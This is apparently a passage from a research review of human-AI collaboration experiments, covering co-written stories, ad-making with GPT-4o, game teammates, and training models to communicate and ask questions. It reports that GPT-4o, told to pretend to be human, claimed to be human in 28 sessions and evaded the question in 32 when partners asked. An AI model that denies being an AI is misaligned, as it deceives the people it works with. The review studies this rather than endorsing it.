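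Uptake = [S(next turn, given the story before this turn) − S(next turn, given the story including this turn)] / S(next turn, given the story before this turn)

Novelty is normally negative, because knowing the story makes a turn easier to predict. A score closer to zero means that the story helped less and the turn was more novel. Uptake is high when a turn makes the next one much easier to predict, which suggests that the partner used the earlier turn's content.

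In one story, a person wrote that the sound of a record made a blue whale's bones tingle, and that the whale changed and climbed onto land. The story so far made this turn only 0.69 bits per token easier to predict, so its novelty was −0.69. The model continued with the whale's body feeling lighter and her flippers gripping the rocky shore, a much more predictable turn with a novelty of −3.60. The person's turn made the model's continuation 2.02 bits per token easier to predict than the earlier story alone did, while the model's turn made the person's next one only 0.29 bits easier.

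The same pattern appeared across the mixed stories. The preceding story accounted for 30% of the surprisal of people's turns and 53% of the models'. Average uptake depended on both the writer of a turn and the partner who wrote the next one:

| | Next turn by a person | Next turn by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by a person | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| Turn by a model | 12.0% | 38.4% |

Fundal and colleagues conclude that people introduce material and models elaborate on it. They describe human-AI writing as a distinct kind of collaboration because the two partners differed far more in novelty and uptake than two people or two models did.

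The partners in a mixed pair can differ more in inventiveness than those in a matched pair even if neither has changed how they write. The preceding story accounted for between 28% and 33% of the surprisal of people's turns, whether they wrote with a person or a model. For models writing with copies of themselves, it accounted for between 50% and 64%, depending on the model. People and models were therefore about as inventive in mixed stories as they were with their own kind.

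The uptake figures are also better evidence of who follows than of whose ideas are better. Models took up a lot from any partner, and slightly more from a copy of themselves than from a person. People took up less overall, and least from models. Each took up more from its own kind, which fits the idea that people and models have different expectations about what comes next, although the two figures for people are close.

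When the researchers replaced the preceding story with a random one from another pair, the random story hardly helped Gemma predict a turn, so the measures depend on what happens in a particular story. Models also used more new words than people did, so a wider vocabulary can't explain why people's turns scored as more novel. The scores don't measure quality, since an irrelevant turn can also be hard to predict. The researchers did not ask readers which stories they preferred.

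The mixed stories came from an earlier study, *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026), which found similar patterns with all four models. The person always wrote first and knew that the partner was a model. Models also adjusted their emotional tone to the person's more than the person adjusted to theirs. In one story about a hard winter and scarce food, the person shifted to hopes of an early spring, and the model's next turn was even more hopeful.

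### Planning, reviewing and revising

If people are the better source of new material, they should be most useful at the start of a project. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* with short stories that went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, either people or GPT-4 Turbo did every job. For others, people did one job and the model did the rest.

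Raters found the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7), but the all-AI stories were much more alike. On a diversity scale where identical stories score 0, they averaged 0.19 and the all-human stories 0.53. Giving people one of the jobs had these effects on the final stories' diversity:

| Job done by people | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
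| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Human planners made the stories more varied with no clear loss of creativity. Human revisers added slightly more variety, but their stories had the lowest average creativity of the four groups, at 4.54. The differences in creativity among these groups were not statistically significant.

Human reviewers added almost no variety, whereas human selectors in the animal experiment clearly improved on GPT-5's choices. The two experiments measured different things, but they also gave people different amounts of control. The selectors' choices were binding, while Li and colleagues think the AI revisers mostly ignored the reviewers' comments. A partner who judges results has little influence unless the judgment can change what happens next, as when someone must approve an agent's work in a shared workspace.

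The rewrites followed a pattern similar to that in the turn-taking stories. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the changes were paraphrases and another 10% added detail to existing material. People more often dropped or transformed part of the plot. One person turned a scene about a young man asleep on a bench into an AI's first experience of consciousness, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

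However, the results can be varied even when the AI supplies the ideas. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared people who wrote from a model's ideas with a model that wrote from people's ideas. The results were more diverse when people did the writing, both for very short stories and for hypotheses about odd events. People working from AI ideas even produced a more diverse set of hypotheses than people working alone.

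One of these tasks asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. The model working alone kept suggesting some form of dark matter drifting across the galaxy, while people's answers included an artist erasing an illusion and aliens draining the stars' energy. Answers were more diverse in most arrangements when the researchers used five models with varied personas instead of one, so part of the sameness comes from everyone using the same system.

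*NarrativeLoom* (2026) also reverses the usual roles by having several AI personas propose ways to continue a story, which people then select and refine. In a study with 50 participants, experts rated the resulting stories significantly higher for originality and on three other measures of creativity. Models can therefore contribute useful material when a system prompts them for varied options and a person chooses among them.

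### Stable differences or present limits

The human advantage in giving instructions narrowed with a different model. When Claude Opus 4.5 took over instructing and selecting in the animal task, the drawings stopped getting worse and finished at 2.25, closing more than half of the gap with the human-led chains. Gemini 3 Pro finished at 1.81. Hu and colleagues tested each of these models in only ten chains. They ran most of their experiments between November 2025 and February 2026, so newer models may do better.

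The people in the task also had no private knowledge of the goal, since GPT-5 saw the same picture of a cat. They were better at noticing what was wrong with the drawing and saying what to change, a skill that models can acquire. Outside an experiment, often only the person knows the goal. A better model could ask about it and help clarify it, but the person would still have to say what they wanted.

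Newer models can also hand over part of the lead when the other partner is better placed. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each controlled one character in a maze, and the pair succeeded as soon as either character reached the exit. On each turn, the model could move its own character or let the person move, with or without suggesting a direction. GPT 5.6 Sol gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games when the person's route was two steps shorter, but always moved first itself when the routes were equal or its own was shorter.

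Whenever GPT 5.6 Sol let its partner move first, it suggested a direction. That was reasonable, because it could see the whole maze and the person could see only the nearby squares. Command R, an older model that solved only 22% of similar mazes alone, showed no sign of choosing the better-placed partner to lead. The only human players were four of the paper's authors, so the experiment is better evidence about the models' choices than about how people in general would respond.

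The tendency to elaborate may be more persistent, since all four models in the storytelling study had it. But developers train these models to follow instructions, and the instructions were to continue the partner's story. Researchers could test this by telling the model to introduce a surprise in each turn and the person to develop it, and then having readers judge the stories. If the roles reversed and the stories were just as good, the original pattern would have come from training and prompting, not from a lasting difference in ability.

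Even as models improve, who should judge the result will depend on the task. People should judge a drawing or story meant for them, and an AI leader that can't predict their opinion will lead its partner in the wrong direction. But when success doesn't depend on taste, as with finding the shortest route through a maze, these experiments give no reason to prefer a human leader to an AI that knows the way.

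## What happens when an AI replaces a human teammate?

When an AI system replaces a human teammate, the remaining people may find it easy or hard to coordinate with, may produce more or less, and may or may not want it as a partner. A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. For example, some of the Overcooked agents earned high scores by cooking alone, with hardly any coordination.

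### Making advertisements with GPT-4o

In October 2024, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with GPT-4o, in an experiment they report in the October 2026 version of *Collaborating with AI Agents*. Of these people, 1,258 worked with the model. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. The researchers paid everyone $9 and offered $100 prizes that depended on both the number and the quality of the ads.

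The partners worked on a shared page next to a chat window. They could write an ad's headline and text, choose one of seven stock photos, or generate a new image with Dall-E 3. GPT-4o could do everything its human partner could except submit an ad. Every ten seconds, the software sent it the current text, the chat and a screenshot of the image, and prompted it to decide whether to act. Its instructions were to pretend to be human and to get its partner's agreement before every action.

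The pretense rarely worked, since 94.5% of the people paired with GPT-4o recognized it as an AI. In 97 sessions, people asked who or what their partner was, or named a system such as ChatGPT. The model admitted to being an AI in 37 of these sessions, claimed to be human in 28 and evaded the question in 32.

People sent 56% more messages to GPT-4o than to a human partner. More of those messages were about the task, such as "Can you generate an image with a professional looking person at a desk?" Messages between people were more often social, such as an apology for going to get coffee.

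People with an AI partner also made 73% fewer text edits themselves, and GPT-4o did about 58% of the writing. In human pairs, the partners' shares necessarily average 50%. The 58% is a rough estimate because the researchers attributed text to the AI whenever more than ten characters appeared at once, which could include text that a person pasted in.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads from mixed pairs scored 0.32 points higher than ads from human pairs for text and 0.14 points lower for images, and raters said they were about equally likely to click on ads from either kind of pair. Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o was good at writing but poor at judging which pictures people would like, whereas two people could discuss the pictures until they found one that suited both.

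Mixed pairs may have scored higher on text partly because they left fewer fields blank. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and mixed pairs filled in each text field about 15 to 17 percentage points more often than human pairs. A blank description would lower a human pair's score even if the rest of its text was good. The mixed pairs' texts were also more alike than the human pairs' texts.

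The researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on X in early 2025, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of pair did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and time spent reading the report. Ads with higher-rated text got slightly more clicks, and Ju and Aral calculate that the mixed pairs' higher-rated text raised their click rate by about 1%. But the margin of error on the overall difference runs from about 6% fewer clicks to 4% more, which is too wide to detect an effect that small, so there is no good evidence that the mixed pairs' ads were more effective.

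The conversation style associated with good results also depended on the partner. In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social messages submitted more ads, while in mixed pairs a larger share of social messages was associated with lower ratings for both text and images. The paper also says that people who kept to the task with GPT-4o were more productive, but this is doubtful because, by its own estimates, someone who wrote only about the task would have submitted about half an ad more than someone who never did, a difference that could easily be chance. These findings are also correlations, and people used to working with AI may both write more direct messages and make better ads.

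### Output per person and output per team

| | Two people | One person and GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads per pair | 7.6 | 5.8 | −24% |
| Ads per person | 3.9 | 5.8 | +50% |

Output per person divides a human pair's output by two but a mixed pair's by one, since a mixed pair has only one person. A mixed pair therefore has higher output per person whenever it makes more than half as many ads as a human pair.

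A human-AI pair could do better than a human pair even if the AI contributed nothing. If one person could have made six ads in 40 minutes alone, GPT-4o did not help them make more, and the 50% increase shows only that two people slowed each other down. Ju and Aral had nobody work alone, and they acknowledge that they can't measure what the AI added.

Human partners could slow each other down in several ways because of the set-up. Both had to confirm each submission, whereas GPT-4o had no part in submitting. The shared page also held only one ad at a time, so the partners couldn't work on separate ads.

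Output per person is still the right measure for some decisions. Two people who each worked with GPT-4o would make about 11.6 ads, compared with 7.6 if they worked with each other. An employer who pays for people's time and wants as many ads as possible should therefore pair each person with GPT-4o. But some of the gain may come from separating the two people. If each could make five ads alone, separating them would account for 2.4 of the four extra ads and GPT-4o for 1.6.

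Neither measure includes a practical advantage of GPT-4o, which never left anyone to finish alone. Ju and Aral excluded 83 (14%) of the human pairs because one partner quit or ran out of time.

### A better player who made the team worse

*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) found that replacing a teammate with a more skilled AI can lower a team's output. The study used Dash and Dine, a part of the video game Super Mario Party in which four players have one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe. The four players, whom the study called a "firm", played as two pairs, and each player had to work with a partner without bumping into the other pair.

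*When AI Teammates Come on Board* (Harvard Business Review, 2024), an interview with Bruce Kogut, reports that 110 pairs played 12 rounds of a game. After the sixth round, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some pairs. This AI is an ordinary computer-controlled character, not a language model.

Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. Only 3% of people did better than the AI. Based on these scores alone, replacing an average person with the AI should have increased a pair's total by about 9%. Instead, the pairs with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients in the first round after the change than pairs that had stayed together. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and had disappeared by the last.

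The researchers think this happens because a team's skill lies partly in its routines. Two people who play together for six rounds learn who goes where without discussing it. In their 2019 plan for the experiment, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut call this tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but can't easily put into words. A player can't pass this knowledge on to a new teammate, however good, so the new pair has to work out its own routine.

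The game results fit this. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, after the AI joined, people became worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into teammates more often. The quick recovery also fits, since five one-minute rounds may be enough to learn a partner's habits in a simple game.

There is evidence that replacing a teammate with an AI has an effect that replacing one with another person doesn't. The researchers also brought in new human players, whom the abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* calls "new hires". When the interviewer objected that any new partner would upset a routine, Kogut pointed to the pairs of people who played alongside a pair with an AI. Their own partners hadn't changed, yet they also did worse in the first round and accounted for half of their firm's loss. Kogut said that only an AI newcomer disrupted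 the neighboring pair in this way. This doesn't show how much a new human partner would have lowered the performance of the pair that received one.

The results also depended on skill. Pairs of weak and average players lost the most, while pairs of very good players collected slightly more ingredients with an AI than before. Columbia Business School suggests that skilled teams' routines made it easier to absorb a new player. If so, routines can either help or hinder when a team changes, and the theory needs to explain which routines help and which hinder. A simpler possible explanation is that good players can pay more attention to the AI's moves because they don't have to concentrate as hard on their own.

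### Less effort and less trust

The people who remained also tried less hard. In surveys halfway through and at the end, players described their teams as less sociable with an AI. According to Harvard Business Review, Kogut believes this reduced their motivation, effort and trust. The bonus scheme may also have contributed, because the researchers paid bonuses to the whole team, so someone with a very good partner, human or machine, could earn one without much effort.

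Most players (84%) preferred human teammates, although an AI teammate was better at the game and could have helped them earn more. The preference did not depend on skill, so even players whose teams did slightly better with an AI did not enjoy it. People also became more suspicious of the AI after playing with it, even as their scores recovered, so last-round scores alone would not show the harm from the replacement.

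Believing that a teammate is an AI may lower a team's performance, even when the teammate is a person. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams had to steer through as many rings as they could. A human expert controlled the supposed AI teammate, but teams with this member got through fewer rings than teams that knew they were all human. The gap depended on difficulty, and hard tasks seemed to hurt the teams with the supposed AI most. However, the expert may not have behaved like an ordinary teammate, so the AI label might not explain the whole difference.

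By the same measure, the Super Mario and advertising experiments agree that a mixed pair produced less than two people did, at least at first. The mixed Super Mario pairs produced only about 4% less over the six rounds, so their output per person nearly doubled, compared with a 50% increase in the advertising experiment. The results seem to conflict because one paper emphasizes output per person and the other emphasizes output per team.

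### Supportive and contrarian teammates

Unlike the AI in Super Mario, some AI teammates can talk, and these also affect how people feel about speaking up. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* describes a study from August and September 2025 that put 905 people into 572 groups of three. Some groups were all human, while others had one or two AI members. The AI members were either supportive, encouraging people and looking for agreement, or contrarian, questioning assumptions and arguing for alternatives.

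Each group discussed one of three tasks by text chat for ten minutes. One task, which has an expert answer, was to rank salvaged items by how useful they would be after a crash in a freezing wilderness. The others were to decide whom a self-driving car should protect and to invent a film plot. People did the task alone before and after the discussion, so the researchers could measure how much each person improved.

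Nobody had told the participants that a teammate might be an AI, and they identified only 31% of their AI teammates as AI. They also mistook 28% of their human teammates for AI. Dislike of AI is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between the groups.

The table compares groups that had AI members with all-human groups. Differences are in standard deviations, and a dash means the researchers found no reliable difference. Psychological safety is the feeling that one can take a risk or admit a mistake in front of the team.

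| AI members | Psychological safety | Quality of discussion | Improvement on the survival task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contrarian | −0.67 | −0.86 | +0.85 |
| One supportive | – | +0.59 | – |
| Two contrarian | −0.88 | – | – |
| Two supportive | – | – | +0.62 |

Compared with people in all-human groups, people in groups with one contrarian AI felt less safe and had a worse discussion, but their rankings improved more. People in groups with one supportive AI had a better discussion, but their rankings did not reliably improve more. Overall satisfaction with the team did not differ reliably between these groups and the all-human ones.

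Disagreement may have helped with the survival task by making people reconsider a ranking that had a right answer. It had no reliable effect on the ethical or creative task. But two supportive AI members also helped with the survival task, so disagreement can't be the only reason. The survival exercise is well known, so the AI members may have known something close to the expert ranking, but that doesn't explain why a single supportive AI didn't help.

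The measure of discussion quality may exaggerate how much the people changed. Raters scored whole transcripts, including the AI's messages, for how well the group shared ideas, engaged with each other and built toward a conclusion. An AI instructed to resist agreement will make a discussion look less collaborative even if the people behave as usual. The measure of psychological safety doesn't have this problem, because it came from the participants' own answers.

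### Keeping the human partner and adding an AI

An AI can also join a human pair without replacing either person. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) compared one person working with AI to two people working with AI. Twenty computer science students, in ten pairs, tried three arrangements. In the first, each student worked alone with an AI. In the second, two students shared a code editor and each had a personal AI. In the third, the two students shared a single AI that spoke to them both.

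The students could talk or type to each other and to the AI. The AI answered questions, commented on code and offered hints when the students had done nothing for a while. The researchers designed it not to give away the solution too early.

Students reported learning together more, and a stronger sense of working with someone, when they had a human partner as well as the AI. They also used significantly less AI-generated code. The effect was strongest when the pair shared one AI. Students said they used it more responsibly when their partner could see what they asked, and felt they should understand a suggestion before applying it.

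This evidence is about students' experience of learning to program, not their output. Students who used less AI-generated code may have thought harder or just worked more slowly. Earlier researchers cited by Daryanto and colleagues found that replacing a human programming partner with an AI can speed up the work and improve the code, but with less of the social contact and mutual support that students value.

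The study also didn't test pairs of students working without AI. Both arrangements that did well included a second person, so that person may have provided most of the benefit. In a course, however, the choice is often whether students who already use AI should also work together, and these results suggest they should.

### Partners that leave people something to do

People may prefer a partner that scores less if it leaves them a meaningful part of the work. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a game in which a person and an AI agent caught targets drifting across a circular field. Targets varied in point value and disappeared when either player caught them. The stated goal was to maximize the team's score.

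The researchers wrote five agents that plan their moves in the same basic way. Ignorant plays as if alone, while the other four add rules meant to make them better partners. Omit avoids targets that the person is already chasing, Divide keeps to a different part of the field, Delay acts at a more human pace, and Bottom-Feeder goes for targets that the person probably won't pursue. Each participant played with two of the five and chose the one they preferred, first with one number of targets on the field and then with another.

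Ignorant had the highest individual score of the five agents, and the people who played with it had the lowest individual scores among the human players. Team scores were much closer. When there were at most five targets at a time, teams with Ignorant scored highest, just ahead of teams with Omit. With up to 15 targets, teams with Omit scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance.

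The AI partners differed far more in how often people chose them than in how well their teams performed. With few targets, people chose Ignorant in only 20% of its pairings, compared with 65% for Omit and 67% for Bottom-Feeder. With many targets, they chose Ignorant in 23%, Omit in 62% and Divide in 68%. People could therefore have a partner they liked much better with almost no loss in team performance.

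Mayer and colleagues then looked for what predicted each choice. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect, but the difference between them did. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded being ahead less than being behind. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets they were already chasing.

The researchers interpret this as a dislike of inequality, and suggest that people want to contribute something that matters. That dislike is hard to separate from annoyance at a partner that gets in the way, because Ignorant both outscored people and took their targets. Unequal scores predicted people's choices in both conditions, while stolen targets predicted them only when there were few targets, which supports the researchers' interpretation. A stronger test would use an agent that outscores its partner without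 ever taking a target the person is chasing.

People expressed these preferences after short games with simple agents. They might tolerate an overbearing partner if their pay depended on the score, although bonuses did not make players in the Super Mario experiment prefer the AI. A person can also make a meaningful contribution without doing half of every job. In Hu and colleagues' drawing task, the pair did well when the person gave all the instructions and GPT-5 did the selecting.

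### Compared with what?

Suppose a doctor working alone reads 70 of 100 scans correctly, and two doctors together read 75. An AI alone reads 90, but a doctor using the AI reads 85, because the doctor sometimes overrules the AI when it is right. The mixed pair does better than one doctor or two, but worse than the AI alone.

The right comparison depends on the question. A hospital thinking of replacing one of two doctors with an AI should compare the mixed pair with the two doctors. To decide whether to give a doctor an AI, it should compare the mixed pair with the doctor alone. To find out whether the doctor improves on the AI's readings, it should compare the mixed pair with the AI alone.

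*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, human-AI systems did better than humans alone, the finding Ju and Aral cite, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. "Human-AI teams do better" therefore means little without a stated comparison. The experiments also date from 2024 or earlier, and as AI systems improve, the AI will more often be the better member and the pair will have a higher standard to beat.

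Most of the experiments on replacement, including the one by Ju and Aral, compare mixed pairs only with human pairs. GPT-4o could probably have produced hundreds of ads by itself in 40 minutes. Without ratings of such ads, we can't tell whether its human partners improved the quality enough to justify making only six ads.

In some tasks, it is unfair to compare a mixed pair with its better member working alone. The Super Mario AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round by itself, and a mixed pair would easily beat that because two players can carry more than one. A pair of AI players is a fairer comparison. They would collect about 15 ingredients if their individual scores added up, compared with about 12 for a mixed pair, but they might get in each other's way.

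How well the better member performs alone may also be irrelevant when the purpose is to help the person. An AI working alone might write the best program in a computer science class, but the students would learn nothing from it.

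## Which changes make mixed pairs work better?

Designers who want a better AI partner can rewrite its prompt, retrain it, change what the two partners see, or change who does what. They can also hide that it is an AI, though people cooperate well with a partner they know is an AI if they can talk to it.

Only tests with people can show that a change helps mixed pairs. Many researchers instead run cheaper tests that pair an AI system with another AI system or with a simulated person (a language model told to act as a user). Results from these tests don't always carry over to people, and those for the humanlike prompt didn't.

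### Instructions for repair

If models fail because they don't check and repair, the easiest remedy is to tell them to. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, collected the mistakes that pairs of GPT-4o made and then wrote a prompt to prevent them. The pairs played four kinds of puzzle in which each copy lacked something the other had. In one, a copy saw a row of four tangrams and had to get its partner to rebuild it. In the others, the copies filled in a grid, looked for differences between two versions of a scene, or found a route through a map. They had up to 30 turns.

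GPT-4o also acted as the judge and listed 1,621 errors in 400 conversations. The researchers sorted these into six types: misreading the picture, poor spatial reasoning, losing track of progress, ignoring feedback, failing to verify, and unclear communication. Ignoring feedback was the best sign of a failing pair, since it occurred in 79% of unsuccessful games and 22% of successful ones. One copy submitted a row of tangrams, learned that two were wrong, tried a different row, and then submitted the first row again.

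The new instructions told both copies to treat their first interpretation as a hypothesis, admit uncertainty, change one thing at a time, respond to all feedback, switch strategy after two failures, and describe things precisely. Success rose from 60.5% in the original 400 games to 70.5% in 200 new ones (p = 0.019). It rose by 7 to 13 percentage points in every puzzle, but no single puzzle's gain was statistically significant, as expected with only 50 new games of each.

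The gain may not have come from better grounding. Most of the instructions are good advice even for someone solving a puzzle alone, and Hernandez and Wilson did not compare their prompt with an equally long one giving general advice. The experiment also had no human participants. One instruction was "Confirm shared understanding before proceeding", which a person might not welcome from a partner that already confirms too much, as GPT-5.2 did in the basket game.

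Other attempts at prompting have also had modest results. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) prompted a small Llama model to ask follow-up questions while it helped simulated users with math problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 12.5%, but the model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

Prompts that help when players have time to think may fail when they have to react to each other's movements. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) tested language models on encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle. At 6,924 moments in recorded games, a model took over from one of the human players and chose the next moves. Methods that had worked in static games did not get the models to balance avoiding collisions and being willing to go first well. The other player was a recording and could not react, so the test only approximates a live encounter.

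### Rewarding short descriptions that work

Training can change habits that prompts don't. Game-playing agents do better with people after practising with varied partners. Researchers have applied a similar idea to language models by having them practise conversation.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) wanted a director that shortens its descriptions once its partner understands them. They had a Gemma 3 model play simulated reference games as the director, with another model as the matcher. Each game had four pictures, and each picture came up five times.

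For every target, the director wrote four candidate descriptions and the matcher made a guess from each. Training then taught the director to prefer the shortest description that had worked to any that was longer or had failed. Suppose the target is a photograph of a man with a kite, and these are the candidates:

| Candidate | Words | Matcher's guess |
|---|---|---|
| The man flying a red kite on the beach | 9 | Right |
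| Man with red kite | 4 | Right |
| Person near the water | 4 | Wrong |
| Red kite | 2 | Wrong |

The director learns to prefer "man with red kite" to each of the other three descriptions because training rewards both success and brevity. If training rewarded only success, both correct descriptions would count equally, and the director would have no reason to drop words. Rewarding only brevity would teach it to say "red kite", which fails.

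When the researchers rewarded only success, the descriptions got 7% longer over a game. When they rewarded only brevity, a GPT-5-mini matcher's accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance.

The combined reward doesn't depend on whether the director's descriptions get shorter over the game, because training only compares candidates for the same target at the same point in the game. But "red kite" may fail in the first block and succeed in the third, when the matcher has seen which picture the man with the kite is in. The director can therefore learn to be brief when the matcher has seen enough to understand a short description. This is closer to a human pact than following the humanlike prompt's fixed instruction to keep cutting words.

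The trained director then described photographs to 65 people and tangrams to 60. Each person played one game with it and one with a comparison model. Over a game, the trained director's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter, while people's success rose by about 16%. With tangrams, its descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

By the last time they saw a picture, people also responded faster to the director trained with the combined reward than to the one trained for success alone. They had seen the pictures equally often in both games, so familiarity can't explain the difference. The director trained for success alone gave much longer descriptions but was more accurate throughout, so the combined reward trades some accuracy for speed.

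This is the best evidence so far that training can get a model to settle on short names that people understand. It fits the view that models lack a habit of grounding, but the experiment also dealt with other possible problems in mixed pairs. The director practised only with an AI matcher, so the two could have developed a private code. But the matcher did not change during practice and had learned from descriptions written by people, which probably kept the director's wording close to people's. For tangrams, the researchers also had to train the director's vision on human descriptions, because at first it couldn't describe the figures distinctly. The director may have succeeded partly because it had learned to see tangrams more as people do.

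People in this experiment were always matchers and could only click on a picture. The model never had to adopt a person's name for something, answer a question or repair a misunderstanding. In the basket game, pairs with a human director and an AI matcher needed the most words, and training a model to direct would not obviously help them.

### Learning brevity from television scripts

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models on examples of people being brief instead of rewarding the outcome. They searched 2,000 television scripts for cases where someone mentions a thing at length and later refers to it in fewer words. The models learned to prefer the shorter phrase over repeating the original, but only after the first mention. They also learned to insert a marker before referring to something again.

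The test was a text-only reference game in which the director describes one of four everyday items, such as a dustpan, without naming it. Over six rounds, the trained Gemma 2 model's descriptions shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama 3.1 model's by 14%, from 48 to 42. Accuracy rose as the descriptions got shorter. The models had never practised this game, so what they had learned was not specific to it. Their scores on a standard benchmark of general ability fell little or not at all.

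Without this training, none of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, formed pacts, and giving them instructions or examples did not work well. Newer models may not need training just to be brief. When Zeng, Paige and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to use one or two words per basket, it did so and remained accurate. But such an instruction helps only if its writer knows when the partner will be ready for short names.

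The matcher in the test was GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear how well people would understand the trained models. Human directors playing with an AI matcher got down to an average of 17 characters, but that average excludes about a third of them, who kept changing their wording, apparently because they thought the task required it. The gap between the models and people in general is therefore smaller than the published comparison suggests.

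Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their models imitate the results of saving effort without weighing effort against success. People usually go back to a longer name when they see that a short one has confused someone, but the researchers leave that behavior to future work.

### Training models to ask

Wu and colleagues blame models' reluctance to ask on the way developers train them. Training usually rewards each reply by itself, and an immediate answer tends to look more helpful than a question. Their method judges a reply by where the conversation goes next:

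1. The model writes several possible replies to a user.
2. For each reply, the model and a simulated user who has a goal in mind continue the conversation for a few turns.
3. A program scores each conversation. It adds points for completing the task and for being engaging, as judged by another model, and subtracts points for length.
4. Training makes replies that led to high scores more likely.

On math problems, the trained model's accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model. The paper correctly reports this as a 32% improvement, but the gain is only four percentage points. In the more important test, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant without knowing which one they had. The trained model increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Higher satisfaction may not mean better understanding, however, because clarifying questions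 can also make people less likely to notice a model's errors.

*SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for both the timing and the content of its questions, and reports more successful tasks and shorter conversations.

A good question is one whose answer would improve the result. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define its value as

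Value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result without asking

Suppose a customer asks for a picture of a family at breakfast to advertise a table, but doesn't say whether the table is oak or glass. If the two are equally likely and only a picture with the right table is useful, guessing succeeds half the time and asking first always succeeds. The question therefore raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so its value is 0.5. A question about the food has no value if the customer doesn't care what the family is eating.

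An assistant can't calculate these values because it doesn't have information about what the customer cares about. The researchers therefore took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and turned the rest into a short request. A small Qwen model could ask questions of a simulated user that had the full description. The model's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description, so recovering six of eight scored 0.75.

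With patient simulated users, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the hidden details, compared with 28% before training. When they couldn't ask questions, the two versions recovered about 14% and 15%, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better.

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 76 people each tried to reproduce six photographs, half with the trained assistant and half with the original one. For each photograph, they wrote a request and then answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they chose. With the trained assistant, the pictures were closer to the photographs, and people answered fewer questions and took less time. This is strong evidence that the training helped with this task, because each person used both assistants and the model had never trained on the images.

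The assistant still has to learn when to stop asking questions. In the experiment with people, it asked a question every turn and let them decide when to stop. In simulations where it could decide for itself, it stopped too soon and recovered less than when it had to ask one question per missing detail. Training it with simulated users who lost patience didn't help it with impatient users.

This kind of question-asking also covers only part of grounding. The assistant learns facts about a picture the person already has in mind, and it starts over with each picture. It doesn't have to agree with the person on a name or remember one from an earlier round.

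### Seeing each other's work

A shared view can reveal a misunderstanding that neither partner has mentioned. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people worked with GPT-4.1 either as the helper, who gave instructions, or as the worker, who placed the pieces. The four puzzles used the same four pieces in different arrangements. For half the pairs, the helper received a picture of the worker's board whenever the worker sent a message.

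Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles (p < 0.001). The researchers compared their pairs with what earlier experiments had found for two people:

| Pattern between two people | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| A shared view improves results | Recurred |
| Helpers use fewer words over time | Recurred for human helpers, but only with a shared view |
| Workers ask for less clarification over time | Recurred with a shared view |
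| Pairs make fewer errors with practice | Did not recur |
| Pairs talk more when they lack a shared view | Did not recur |
| Partners build up a shared vocabulary | Mostly did not recur, though people adopted the model's piece numbers |

The recurring patterns mostly depended on the picture of the board, while the others required the partners to build on earlier conversation. In one shared-view game, a human helper told GPT-4.1 to place a piece and then to rotate it by 90 degrees. The view let the pair fix the mistake, but when the same piece came up in the next puzzle, the model placed it the original way again and the person had to repeat the correction.

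When GPT-4.1 was the helper and could not see the board, its messages got shorter over the puzzles. Poelitz and colleagues think this was because it checked and clarified less, not because the pair understood each other better.

The experiment had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs, so some of the differences from earlier experiments may come from the chat interface rather than the model. Still, the benefit of a shared view is one of the better supported results here, because it was found with human participants and matches earlier findings with human pairs.

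### Shared memory and approval steps

A team can also lose useful advice after someone has given it. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) studied this with 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology. An AI agent worked alone, with one simulated person, or with two. One simulated colleague was told to concentrate on the data and the other on what the question meant. All 1,482 sessions used the model DeepSeek V3.2 for every role.

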